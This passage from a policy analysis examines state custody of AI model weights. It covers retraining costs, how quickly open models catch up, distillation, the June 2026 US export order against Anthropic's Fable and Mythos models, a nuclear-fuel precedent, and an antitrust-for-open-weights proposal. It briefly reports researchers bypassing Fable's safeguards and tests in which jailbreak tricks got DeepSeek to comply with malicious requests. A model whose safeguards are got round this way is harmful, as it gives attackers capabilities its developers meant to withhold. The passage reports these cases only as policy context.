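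Several other estimates are near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, ranging from just under threefold to fourfold a year, including a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

The cost of some models may also fall more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress comes from growing compute budgets. Two changes could account for most of the gain between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. The benefit of both depends on the scale of training. If the savings are largest for the biggest models, a government that funded a medium-sized one might keep its leverage longer than the table suggests.

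Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has produced several of these estimates. Its article *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the compute needed for the main training stage falls severalfold each year, but warns against trusting the specific numbers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimates how much models improve each year on a fixed compute budget. The estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 points on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

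Comparing two real models gives a rough check. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch's index of general capability. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, scored 148. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much training compute, though it labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Moonshot could learn from everything that other companies had published or sold in the meantime, but a developer trying to replace a model in custody could do the same.

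A government would be unwise to count on leverage worth more than about a third of the original cost after one year, and it could easily have much less.

### When an open model will do

For a general-purpose chatbot, the developer may not need to retrain anything. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or eight points on its index. The lag is longer for some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months in September for a test of working out furniture assembly from photographs, and six to seven months in October for cybersecurity.

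These tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's average, the lag would be closer to eight months. But the private results could overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through commercial hosts, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

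*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) judges open models by the work customers pay for. Cloutier and colleagues wrote that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and multi-step tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth. They believed that a year and a half earlier, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, then the best-known open model.

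If a state-funded model equalled the best in the world when it was finished, an open model would probably match it within four to eight months. Most state-funded models start well behind the best. The Dutch government would have gained little leverage by withholding GPT-NL's weights, since a company that lost access could have immediately downloaded a better model.

To switch, the developer still has to adapt the open model to its product, test it again and persuade customers that it is as good. A hospital might need months to approve a replacement. During that time the state has some leverage, even over a developer whose own model is no better than the open one.

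### What custody doesn't hold

The developer's staff know which experiments failed and take that knowledge with them, which can save a lot of money. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that final training runs account for only a minority of companies' spending on compute for research and development (*Our latest work*). If the state's $50 million paid for the experiments as well as the final run, repeating the final run alone would cost less than $25 million, even on the first day.

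The developer normally keeps its code and training data too, because it brought them to the government's machines. A state could treat everything on the machines as confidential and check whatever leaves, as NHS England does. But it couldn't be sure that the developer had deleted the copies it already had.

Distillation is harder to prevent. A developer that sells a chatbot sees its customers' questions and the model's answers, and can train another model on them. If a million daily users each asked ten questions and received 500-token answers, the service would produce five billion tokens a day, or 1.8 trillion a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers now train on trillions of data points, so this would be a useful amount of text even though much of it would be repetitive.

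The state could ban the developer from keeping these records, or let customers send their questions directly to the government host. Either would also make it harder for the developer to find and fix what its customers dislike. A distilled model has only part of the original's ability, but a company facing a shutdown might settle for that.

### Where the hold lasts longer

The leverage from custody lasts longest when nobody can repeat the training, as with Foresight, which was trained on patient records. R is then effectively infinite, and the developer's only alternatives are a weaker model or none. A tax authority or court system with unique records would be in a similar position.

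Custody also gives more leverage when the training run was very large. If retraining costs fell threefold each year, replacing a $1 billion model would cost $333 million after one year and $111 million after two. If they fell sixfold, it would cost $167 million and $28 million. Most companies would hesitate to spend even $28 million. An open model of similar quality would still undercut this leverage, though, and a company that can make good use of a billion dollars' worth of compute can usually find compute elsewhere.

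In markets where a few months matter, the lost income can be much larger than the cost of training. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. If a company of that size lost all its sales, it would lose $50 million in revenue in less than seven hours.

A fast market also makes the model obsolete sooner. If rivals overtake it in six months, the developer has little to lose from losing access to it a month later. The state has the most leverage in the first weeks after launch, so a government that wants safety tests or cheap access for hospitals should set early deadlines for them. It would have to rely on the courts to enforce an obligation due in the third year.

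### Whether the state would carry out the threat

The formula assumes that the developer believes the threat. Shutting down a popular service hurts its users as well as its owner, and some of those users may be schools and hospitals.

Suppose the service earns the developer $1 million a month and is worth $5 million a month to the public. A four-month shutdown would cost the developer $4 million and the public $20 million. A government might still shut the service down to show future developers that it keeps its word. But a developer that knew these figures would probably expect the government to back down first. NHS England didn't have this problem with Foresight, because no patient's care depended on the model.

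A host has more credible options than a complete shutdown. It could refuse to load the developer's next version, or cap the number of commercial customers without restricting public bodies. If the contract gave it a licence, it could also keep the service running but stop paying the developer, which would lose its income while users lost nothing until the model became outdated. ICANN can similarly bring in a backup operator to run a failing domain registry.

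The state could threaten to publish the weights instead, if the contract allowed it. This threat works even when the developer has its own copy, because the developer would lose the exclusive right to sell the model. Publication would also please most users. But the state could publish the weights only once, and couldn't responsibly do so if the model were dangerous. The developer also wouldn't care much about the threat after an open model had caught up.

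### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 a US government order got two of the world's best models withdrawn within hours, although their weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. Baker cites this order as a warning to Europe.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic received a letter at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, including those it employed, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no specific details of the danger. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical effect "a global kill switch", since Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality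 in real time and cut off everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the cause. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same ones in Anthropic's later tests.

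The Commerce Department's letter relied on export law. It was an "is informed" notice, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce had used such notices fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The notice was also the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

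Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by a set list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

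Neither provision settles whether a person receives an export by asking a model a question and getting an answer. The Commerce Department's rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but the department said in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology isn't a release. Fable's users never see its weights. Commerce could reply that users can extract the model's abilities from its answers through distillation. Against this, the Harvard essay argues that the rules exclude software in the form that computers run, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

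Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. He thought export law applied most clearly to the weights, but a control on weights that never leave Anthropic's servers would affect only the company's foreign staff. He also noted that export controls hadn't traditionally covered remote access, which is why the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

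No court decided the question. Legion, an American legal software company with Canadian developers, sued on 23 June, claiming the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026).

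The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, on 30 June it lifted the controls, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models.

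Anthropic also promised the government computing power for its tests and earlier access to new models. Some of this continued work begun nearly two years before, so it isn't clear how much of it resulted from the order.

The case weakens the argument that a state needs custody to stop a model, and it bears on whether a government would switch off a popular service. Anthropic objected that the order withdrew a model used by hundreds of millions of people (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*), and the government went ahead anyway. But users could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products. Rozenshtein observed that the government had its own reason to end the dispute quickly, since a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

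The government needed even less force with OpenAI. SAN, a news site, cites a Guardian report that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners, each approved by the government. OpenAI agreed to this at the White House's request. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a "de facto" licensing system for AI models, with rules the administration had still not published.

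All of this depends on the government having the developer within reach. Anthropic obeyed because its offices, staff and servers are largely in the United States. A smaller country whose leading developer could move abroad would have no equivalent power, so it would gain more from custody than the United States would. Custody under a clear contract would also help the state avoid a dispute over what counts as an export, like the one over encryption. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and a Berkeley student who wanted to publish his own program sued. SAN reports that a judge ruled in his favour, that President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list in 1996, and that regulators later loosened the rules again.

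The order could also work only because Anthropic hadn't published the weights. Export rules exempt widely disseminated software, and the order couldn't have recovered copies users had already downloaded.

### When the state owned the nuclear fuel

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies run nuclear power stations, but the U.S. federal government kept ownership of all "special nuclear material", mainly enriched uranium and plutonium. According to the U.S. Code, the law provided compensation for anyone who already owned some. Reactor operators leased their fuel from the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry.

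President Lyndon Johnson ended mandatory government ownership of nuclear fuel on 26 August 1964, saying in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964) that the requirement was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". The government had decided that it could let companies own the fuel and still control what they did with it; nobody had found a way around the requirement. Section 20 of the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) left the government's powers to regulate nuclear material and exports intact. Lyall Johnson, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, noted in *AEC Regulation of Privately Owned Special Nuclear Material* (1966) that the law also changed how the Commission regulated and distributed the material.

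Leasing took several more years to end. Under *42 USC 2073*, after the end of 1970 the Commission could distribute fuel to licensed reactors only by selling it, and it had to end the remaining leases by the end of June 1973.

This is a weak precedent for licensing developers and leaving the weights in their hands. Regulators can license private owners of uranium fairly safely because if an operator diverts ten kilograms, an inspector can find the loss by weighing what is left. Someone who steals a model's weights copies the file and leaves the original in place, so checking the original would not reveal the theft. Copying a model also takes only a few minutes and a disk, whereas making more enriched uranium takes an enrichment plant, which only the government had in 1964.

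A reactor also uses up its fuel, so an operator that quarrelled with the Commission could run for a while on what was already in the reactor but would then need more. Each delivery therefore renewed the government's leverage. A model doesn't wear out, so its developer never needs a second copy of the same weights.

Computing power is the closest thing to uranium in AI. Every answer takes processor time that a developer can't store or copy, so a state that provides free inference has something to withhold for as long as the service runs. Serving a model the size of the larger Apertus to a million daily users would cost about €24 million a year on the earlier estimate. A developer that got this free would lose that subsidy every year if it left, whereas repeating a $50 million training run two years later might have a one-time cost of $1.4 million to $5.6 million. But the state would have to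 keep paying for the machines, and a developer with a profitable service could rent its own.

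## Which developers would accept custody

Custody gives a state leverage only over developers that agree to it. A developer deciding whether to accept would compare the value of the compute with the income that custody would cost it and the expense of complying. It should accept if

C > rY + K

- C is what the compute is worth to the developer, usually the price it would otherwise pay.
- Y is the income it expects from the model.
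- r is the share of that income it expects to lose because of custody.
- K is the cost of complying, such as lawyers, security staff and adapting software to the host's machines.

Suppose a state offers $50 million worth of compute to a start-up and to a large laboratory. The start-up expects its model to earn $100 million and thinks custody will cost it 30 per cent of that, or $30 million, because it has no other product and some customers may stay away. The laboratory expects to earn $10 billion and thinks custody will cost it 1 per cent, or $100 million.

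| | Start-up | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the compute | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected income | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Expected loss from custody | $30 million | $100 million |
| Decision | Accepts if complying costs less than $20 million | Refuses |
| Largest share of income it would risk if complying were free | 50 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

These figures are invented, and strictly speaking the firms should count lost profit, since losing a customer also saves the cost of serving them. But the laboratory would refuse under almost any plausible figures, because $50 million is so small compared with its income.

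The compute may be worth more or less to a developer than its price. A start-up that can't raise $50 million elsewhere couldn't train its model without the state's offer, so it might accept custody even if it expected to lose most of its income. A European start-up that can get enough free computing time through EuroHPC's ordinary calls, which let it keep the weights, has no reason to accept custody in exchange for time on the same machines.

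Developers with little income to lose or no alternative are the most willing to accept custody. The arrangement would therefore attract mostly small companies, even if the government wants influence over the largest ones.

### Commercial objections and possible contract terms

A developer may worry first about its trade secrets. The host could promise to give each developer separate machines, forbid its staff to study the weights and pay a fixed sum if they leak. A payment of $30 million could cover everything a start-up expects to lose but would hardly matter to a large laboratory. A ban on studying the weights would also prevent the state from inspecting the model, so the contract would need to name the inspectors and the tests they may run.

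Slow updates could hurt a leading developer more. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. If a host took 30 days to approve each new version, a developer with that lead would lose about a third of it. Public computing centres aren't used to working faster. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *High-Performance Computing AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives review times of four months for regular applications for machine time and six months for the largest, though small ones take two weeks.

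A contract could let a new version go live after five working days unless the host found one of an agreed list of faults. The developer could install urgent security fixes immediately and have the host test them afterwards. This would work for routine updates, but a host that feared blame for a dangerous model would be tempted to find a fault every time.

Limited serving capacity is harder to fix. EuroHPC's regular allocations last 12 months, but a chatbot has to run for as long as it has customers. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) reports that, according to experts, AI projects often need flexible access on demand, without having to bid for time on a shared system.

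EuroHPC expects its largest AI Factories, centres built around AI supercomputers, to have about 25,000 advanced processors each. The earlier estimate for the larger Apertus model was about 930 processors per million daily users. At that rate, an AI Factory of this size could serve about 27 million daily users if it did nothing else, which is plenty for a national service but too few for a popular global one.

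The state could guarantee the developer a minimum capacity and compensate it for any shortfall. It could also let the developer use a commercial cloud for the overflow, but the weights would then be on machines that the state doesn't control. Encryption and contracts with the cloud company would reduce the risk of a leak, but they wouldn't restore the state's control.

A bank or ministry that wants a model on its own premises, as many of GPT-NL's customers do, would object to exclusive custody because it rules this out. A contract could solve the problem only by allowing another copy. Customers who only fear a shutdown are easier to reassure, because the state can promise six months' notice and keep the service running in the meantime.

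Investors would worry that they couldn't sell the company, since its most valuable asset would sit on a government machine. To reassure them, the contract could pass automatically to any buyer that met published conditions. It could also let the developer take its model back for a fixed price, such as $60 million (the $50 million of compute plus 20%). Investors would know the most that custody could cost them, but the price would also limit the state's leverage to $60 million.

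Foreign customers may not want to send confidential questions to a machine that another country's government operates. A second host in the customer's country would help, but then neither government could stop the model alone. A contract also cannot protect foreign customers from later export controls, like those the United States imposed in June 2026. A start-up that builds a model for one country's language would therefore lose little from government custody, but a company with customers in a hundred countries might lose a lot.

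### Why a custodian's power discourages investment

Even if the developer accepted all the terms, the custodian might try to change them later. Economists call it hold-up when one party makes an investment it can't take back and the other exploits the resulting dependence.

Suppose the developer could spend $10 million improving its model for hospitals, which would bring in an extra $16 million. Once the developer has spent the money, the custodian can demand half the extra income in return for keeping the model online. The developer would then receive $8 million, less than it spent. If it expects such a demand, it won't make the improvement, and the custodian will have no extra income to share. Even an honest custodian might make this demand if a new minister had different priorities.

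*The costs and benefits of ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) explains why a better contract can't remove the problem entirely. It distinguishes specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. Listing every possible use of an asset is expensive, so one party may buy all the residual rights, which is how the paper defines ownership. Losing those rights distorts the other party's decisions.

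In Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership, one firm should buy another when gaining control would raise the productivity of the buyer's management more than losing control would lower that of the other firm's management. For a commercial chatbot, the developer's continuing work probably matters most, so the developer should keep the residual rights, meaning those the contract doesn't assign, and the state should have only a short list of specific rights. Foresight is different because much of its value comes from records that NHS England controls.

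Hold-up can also hurt the state, which can't take back the compute once the developer has trained its model. Custody protects the state by giving it something the developer wants. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, compares such safeguards to hostages and contrasts reciprocal acts that protect a relationship with unilateral threats made in conflict and rivalry. Custody becomes a unilateral threat if the state holds the model and risks nothing itself.

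The state could put up security of its own by depositing $20 million with a bank, which the developer would receive if the state shut the model down for a reason not covered by the contract. The deposit would give officials a reason to keep their word. If the state refused to make one, developers could take that as a sign that it might not honor the contract.

Williamson also warns that whoever holds a hostage may be tempted to keep it if it is valuable to them. Unencrypted weights are therefore a poor hostage, since the state could run or publish the model. The developer could prevent this by keeping the decryption key and entering it only to start the service, but the state could not then run the model on its own. A government has to choose between a safeguard developers would trust and a backup it could use.

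### Limiting what the custodian can do

A fixed list of events that allow the state to intervene is the simplest protection for developers. If the state can suspend a model only after it fails a named safety test, the developer can estimate the risk of suspension and try to avoid it. But a short list won't cover a danger that nobody foresaw, and a clause broad enough to cover it brings back the uncertainty. A reasonable compromise would let the state suspend the model for up to 14 days in an emergency, then require a court's permission to extend the suspension.

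An independent custodian could help if both parties chose its board and it were funded several years in advance. A minister who wanted cheaper access for hospitals then couldn't simply order it to switch the model off. The custodian might become too cautious, though, because its staff would be blamed for a disaster but gain little from approving updates quickly. It also couldn't stop the government from passing a new law or using its power as a customer, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

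An end date for custody would probably persuade more developers than either of these, and the state would give up little by setting one because its leverage fades anyway. If the large laboratory expected its $10 billion to arrive evenly over four years, one year of custody would put only $2.5 billion of income at risk. A 1 per cent loss would be $25 million, so the laboratory would accept the $50 million of compute if complying cost less than the remaining $25 million.

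Most models probably earn more of their income early, before rivals catch up. If 60 per cent of the income arrived in the first year, the loss would be $60 million and the laboratory would still refuse. The state could start custody later, but it would then miss the period when it has the most leverage.

### Who still needs public compute

At $3 per processor-hour, $50 million buys 16.7 million hours, enough to run all 25,000 processors in one of the largest AI Factories for about four weeks. A company with 100,000 similar processors can do the same computing in a week.

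The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking puts total investment in its supercomputers and AI Factories at about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027, or roughly €1.4 billion a year. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. If carried out, the plan would average $125 billion a year, more than 70 times as much. At the revenue rate Cloutier and colleagues reported, Anthropic would take in the equivalent of EuroHPC's seven-year total in about two months.

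Europe plans several "gigafactories" that would narrow the gap somewhat. Each would have more than 100,000 processors and cost €4 billion to €5 billion, which Europe expects private partners to help pay. A large laboratory might use such a site, but it would be one of several customers and could build its own.

Davies and Vipra found that most researchers and start-ups mainly want small clusters for development work, along with software and technical support. Custody is a poor fit for such small grants of compute, because much of the cost of complying is the same for a small model as for a large one. A start-up that received $500,000 of compute wouldn't spend $400,000 on lawyers and secure hosting.

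Custody would be acceptable to a fairly narrow group of developers that need tens of millions of dollars' worth of compute and can't easily get it from investors. This group might include companies training a large model for a language with few speakers, or for use in courts or public health. Losing income from the weights would matter even less to a university or a charity, but its staff may insist on publishing them.

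These developers could still make money for their owners at public expense. Davies and Vipra call this "value capture" and report that governments rarely ask for equity or a share of profits. A government that mainly wants a return for taxpayers should probably seek equity or a profit share before custody, since a shareholder benefits from a successful model without running a data centre.

### What else a state could offer a large laboratory

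Large laboratories can buy processors, but they can't always get enough electricity or permission to build. A gigafactory needs 100 to 250 megawatts, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. A state can offer land that already has a power connection. In the example above, the laboratory would accept custody in return for a site if getting the site earlier was worth more than the $100 million it expected to lose plus the cost of complying.

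Electricity also gives the state leverage after training, because a data centre needs it constantly. But cutting off a whole site would be a disproportionate response to a late safety report, and would stop models unrelated to the dispute. A threat to end an electricity discount if the developer broke its promises would be more believable.

Contracts are more useful for obtaining a copy of a model, as happened at Los Alamos, than for obtaining the only copy. Anthropic refused to change its limits for the Pentagon, which shows that even a very large customer can't get every concession it wants.

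Legal protection costs the state little money, and companies can't buy it from anyone else.

### Trading antitrust protection for open models

In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed a trade in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. American laboratories would be protected from antitrust liability when they cooperate on safety and against the theft or distillation of their models. In return, they would publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had assessed the risks. The plan involves open release rather than custody, but it is a useful test of what large laboratories might give up for something other than compute.

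The proposal is a response to the popularity of Chinese open models, which accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones. The Manhattan Institute partly blames American companies for publishing models too irregularly for developers to plan around them. It also cites government tests from 2025 in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

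Laboratories have reason to want protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. An agreement to delay new models could qualify. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new lawsuit over alleged coordination of this kind.

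The trade also has an advantage over a one-time grant of compute because each side would keep something to withhold, much as Williamson recommends. If Congress withdrew the protection, the laboratories could stop publishing new models, and if the laboratories missed a release, they would lose the protection. Nobody could take back the models already published, but those would be only part of what the laboratories had promised.

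One objection is that laboratories may not need to publish their weights to get protection from antitrust law. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Justice Department antitrust head Stanley Woodward suggested that existing law already allows coordination on safety and invited companies to bring their concerns to him. Most of the unnamed experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. A laboratory that could get guidance without publishing its weights would have little reason to publish them in exchange for a safe harbour.

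Guidance might not cover everything the companies want. A 2014 policy statement lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq notes that it doesn't necessarily settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. An exemption would matter most for such agreements, which are also the most likely to harm customers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the largest companies from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse".

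Anthropic, the laboratory that has asked most publicly for an antitrust waiver, may also be unwilling to accept custody in return. Its Dario Amodei has called for a narrow waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. But Anthropic had never released an open model, according to Masnick (2026) in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Amodei's reason is the loss of control that comes with open release, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A laboratory that already publishes some models, as OpenAI has with gpt-oss, would give up less.

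A release also has to be good enough to attract users. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models in December, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, by Raschka's count. An American laboratory that published only models with a six-month lag would probably lose to the Chinese competition on quality. If it published newer ones, it would give away models still earning money. If this cost the laboratory in the example 5 per cent of its $10 billion, the antitrust protection would have to be worth more than $500 million a model. The Manhattan Institute accepts that the range of suitable models may be narrow.

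Independent evaluation is the least developed part of the plan. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation approaches that the paper checked for, and most met none. The White House's voluntary review framework for AI models apparently leaves out open ones, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Congress would have to find evaluators and decide what counts as a pass before the first scheduled release.

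A state could ask for less than the full model. *Position* (2025) argues that regulators should require leading laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their models. A laboratory would presumably lose fewer sales by publishing an analog than by publishing the full model, but researchers couldn't assume that the two had the same faults.

Laboratories may grant inspection without handing over weights. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog TheZvi. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors get access to versions of a model saved during training, source code and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months. According to the post, this falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised, and OpenAI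 may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports. Still, an inspector could learn more from this access than from the weights alone, and OpenAI agreed to it without giving up control of its models.
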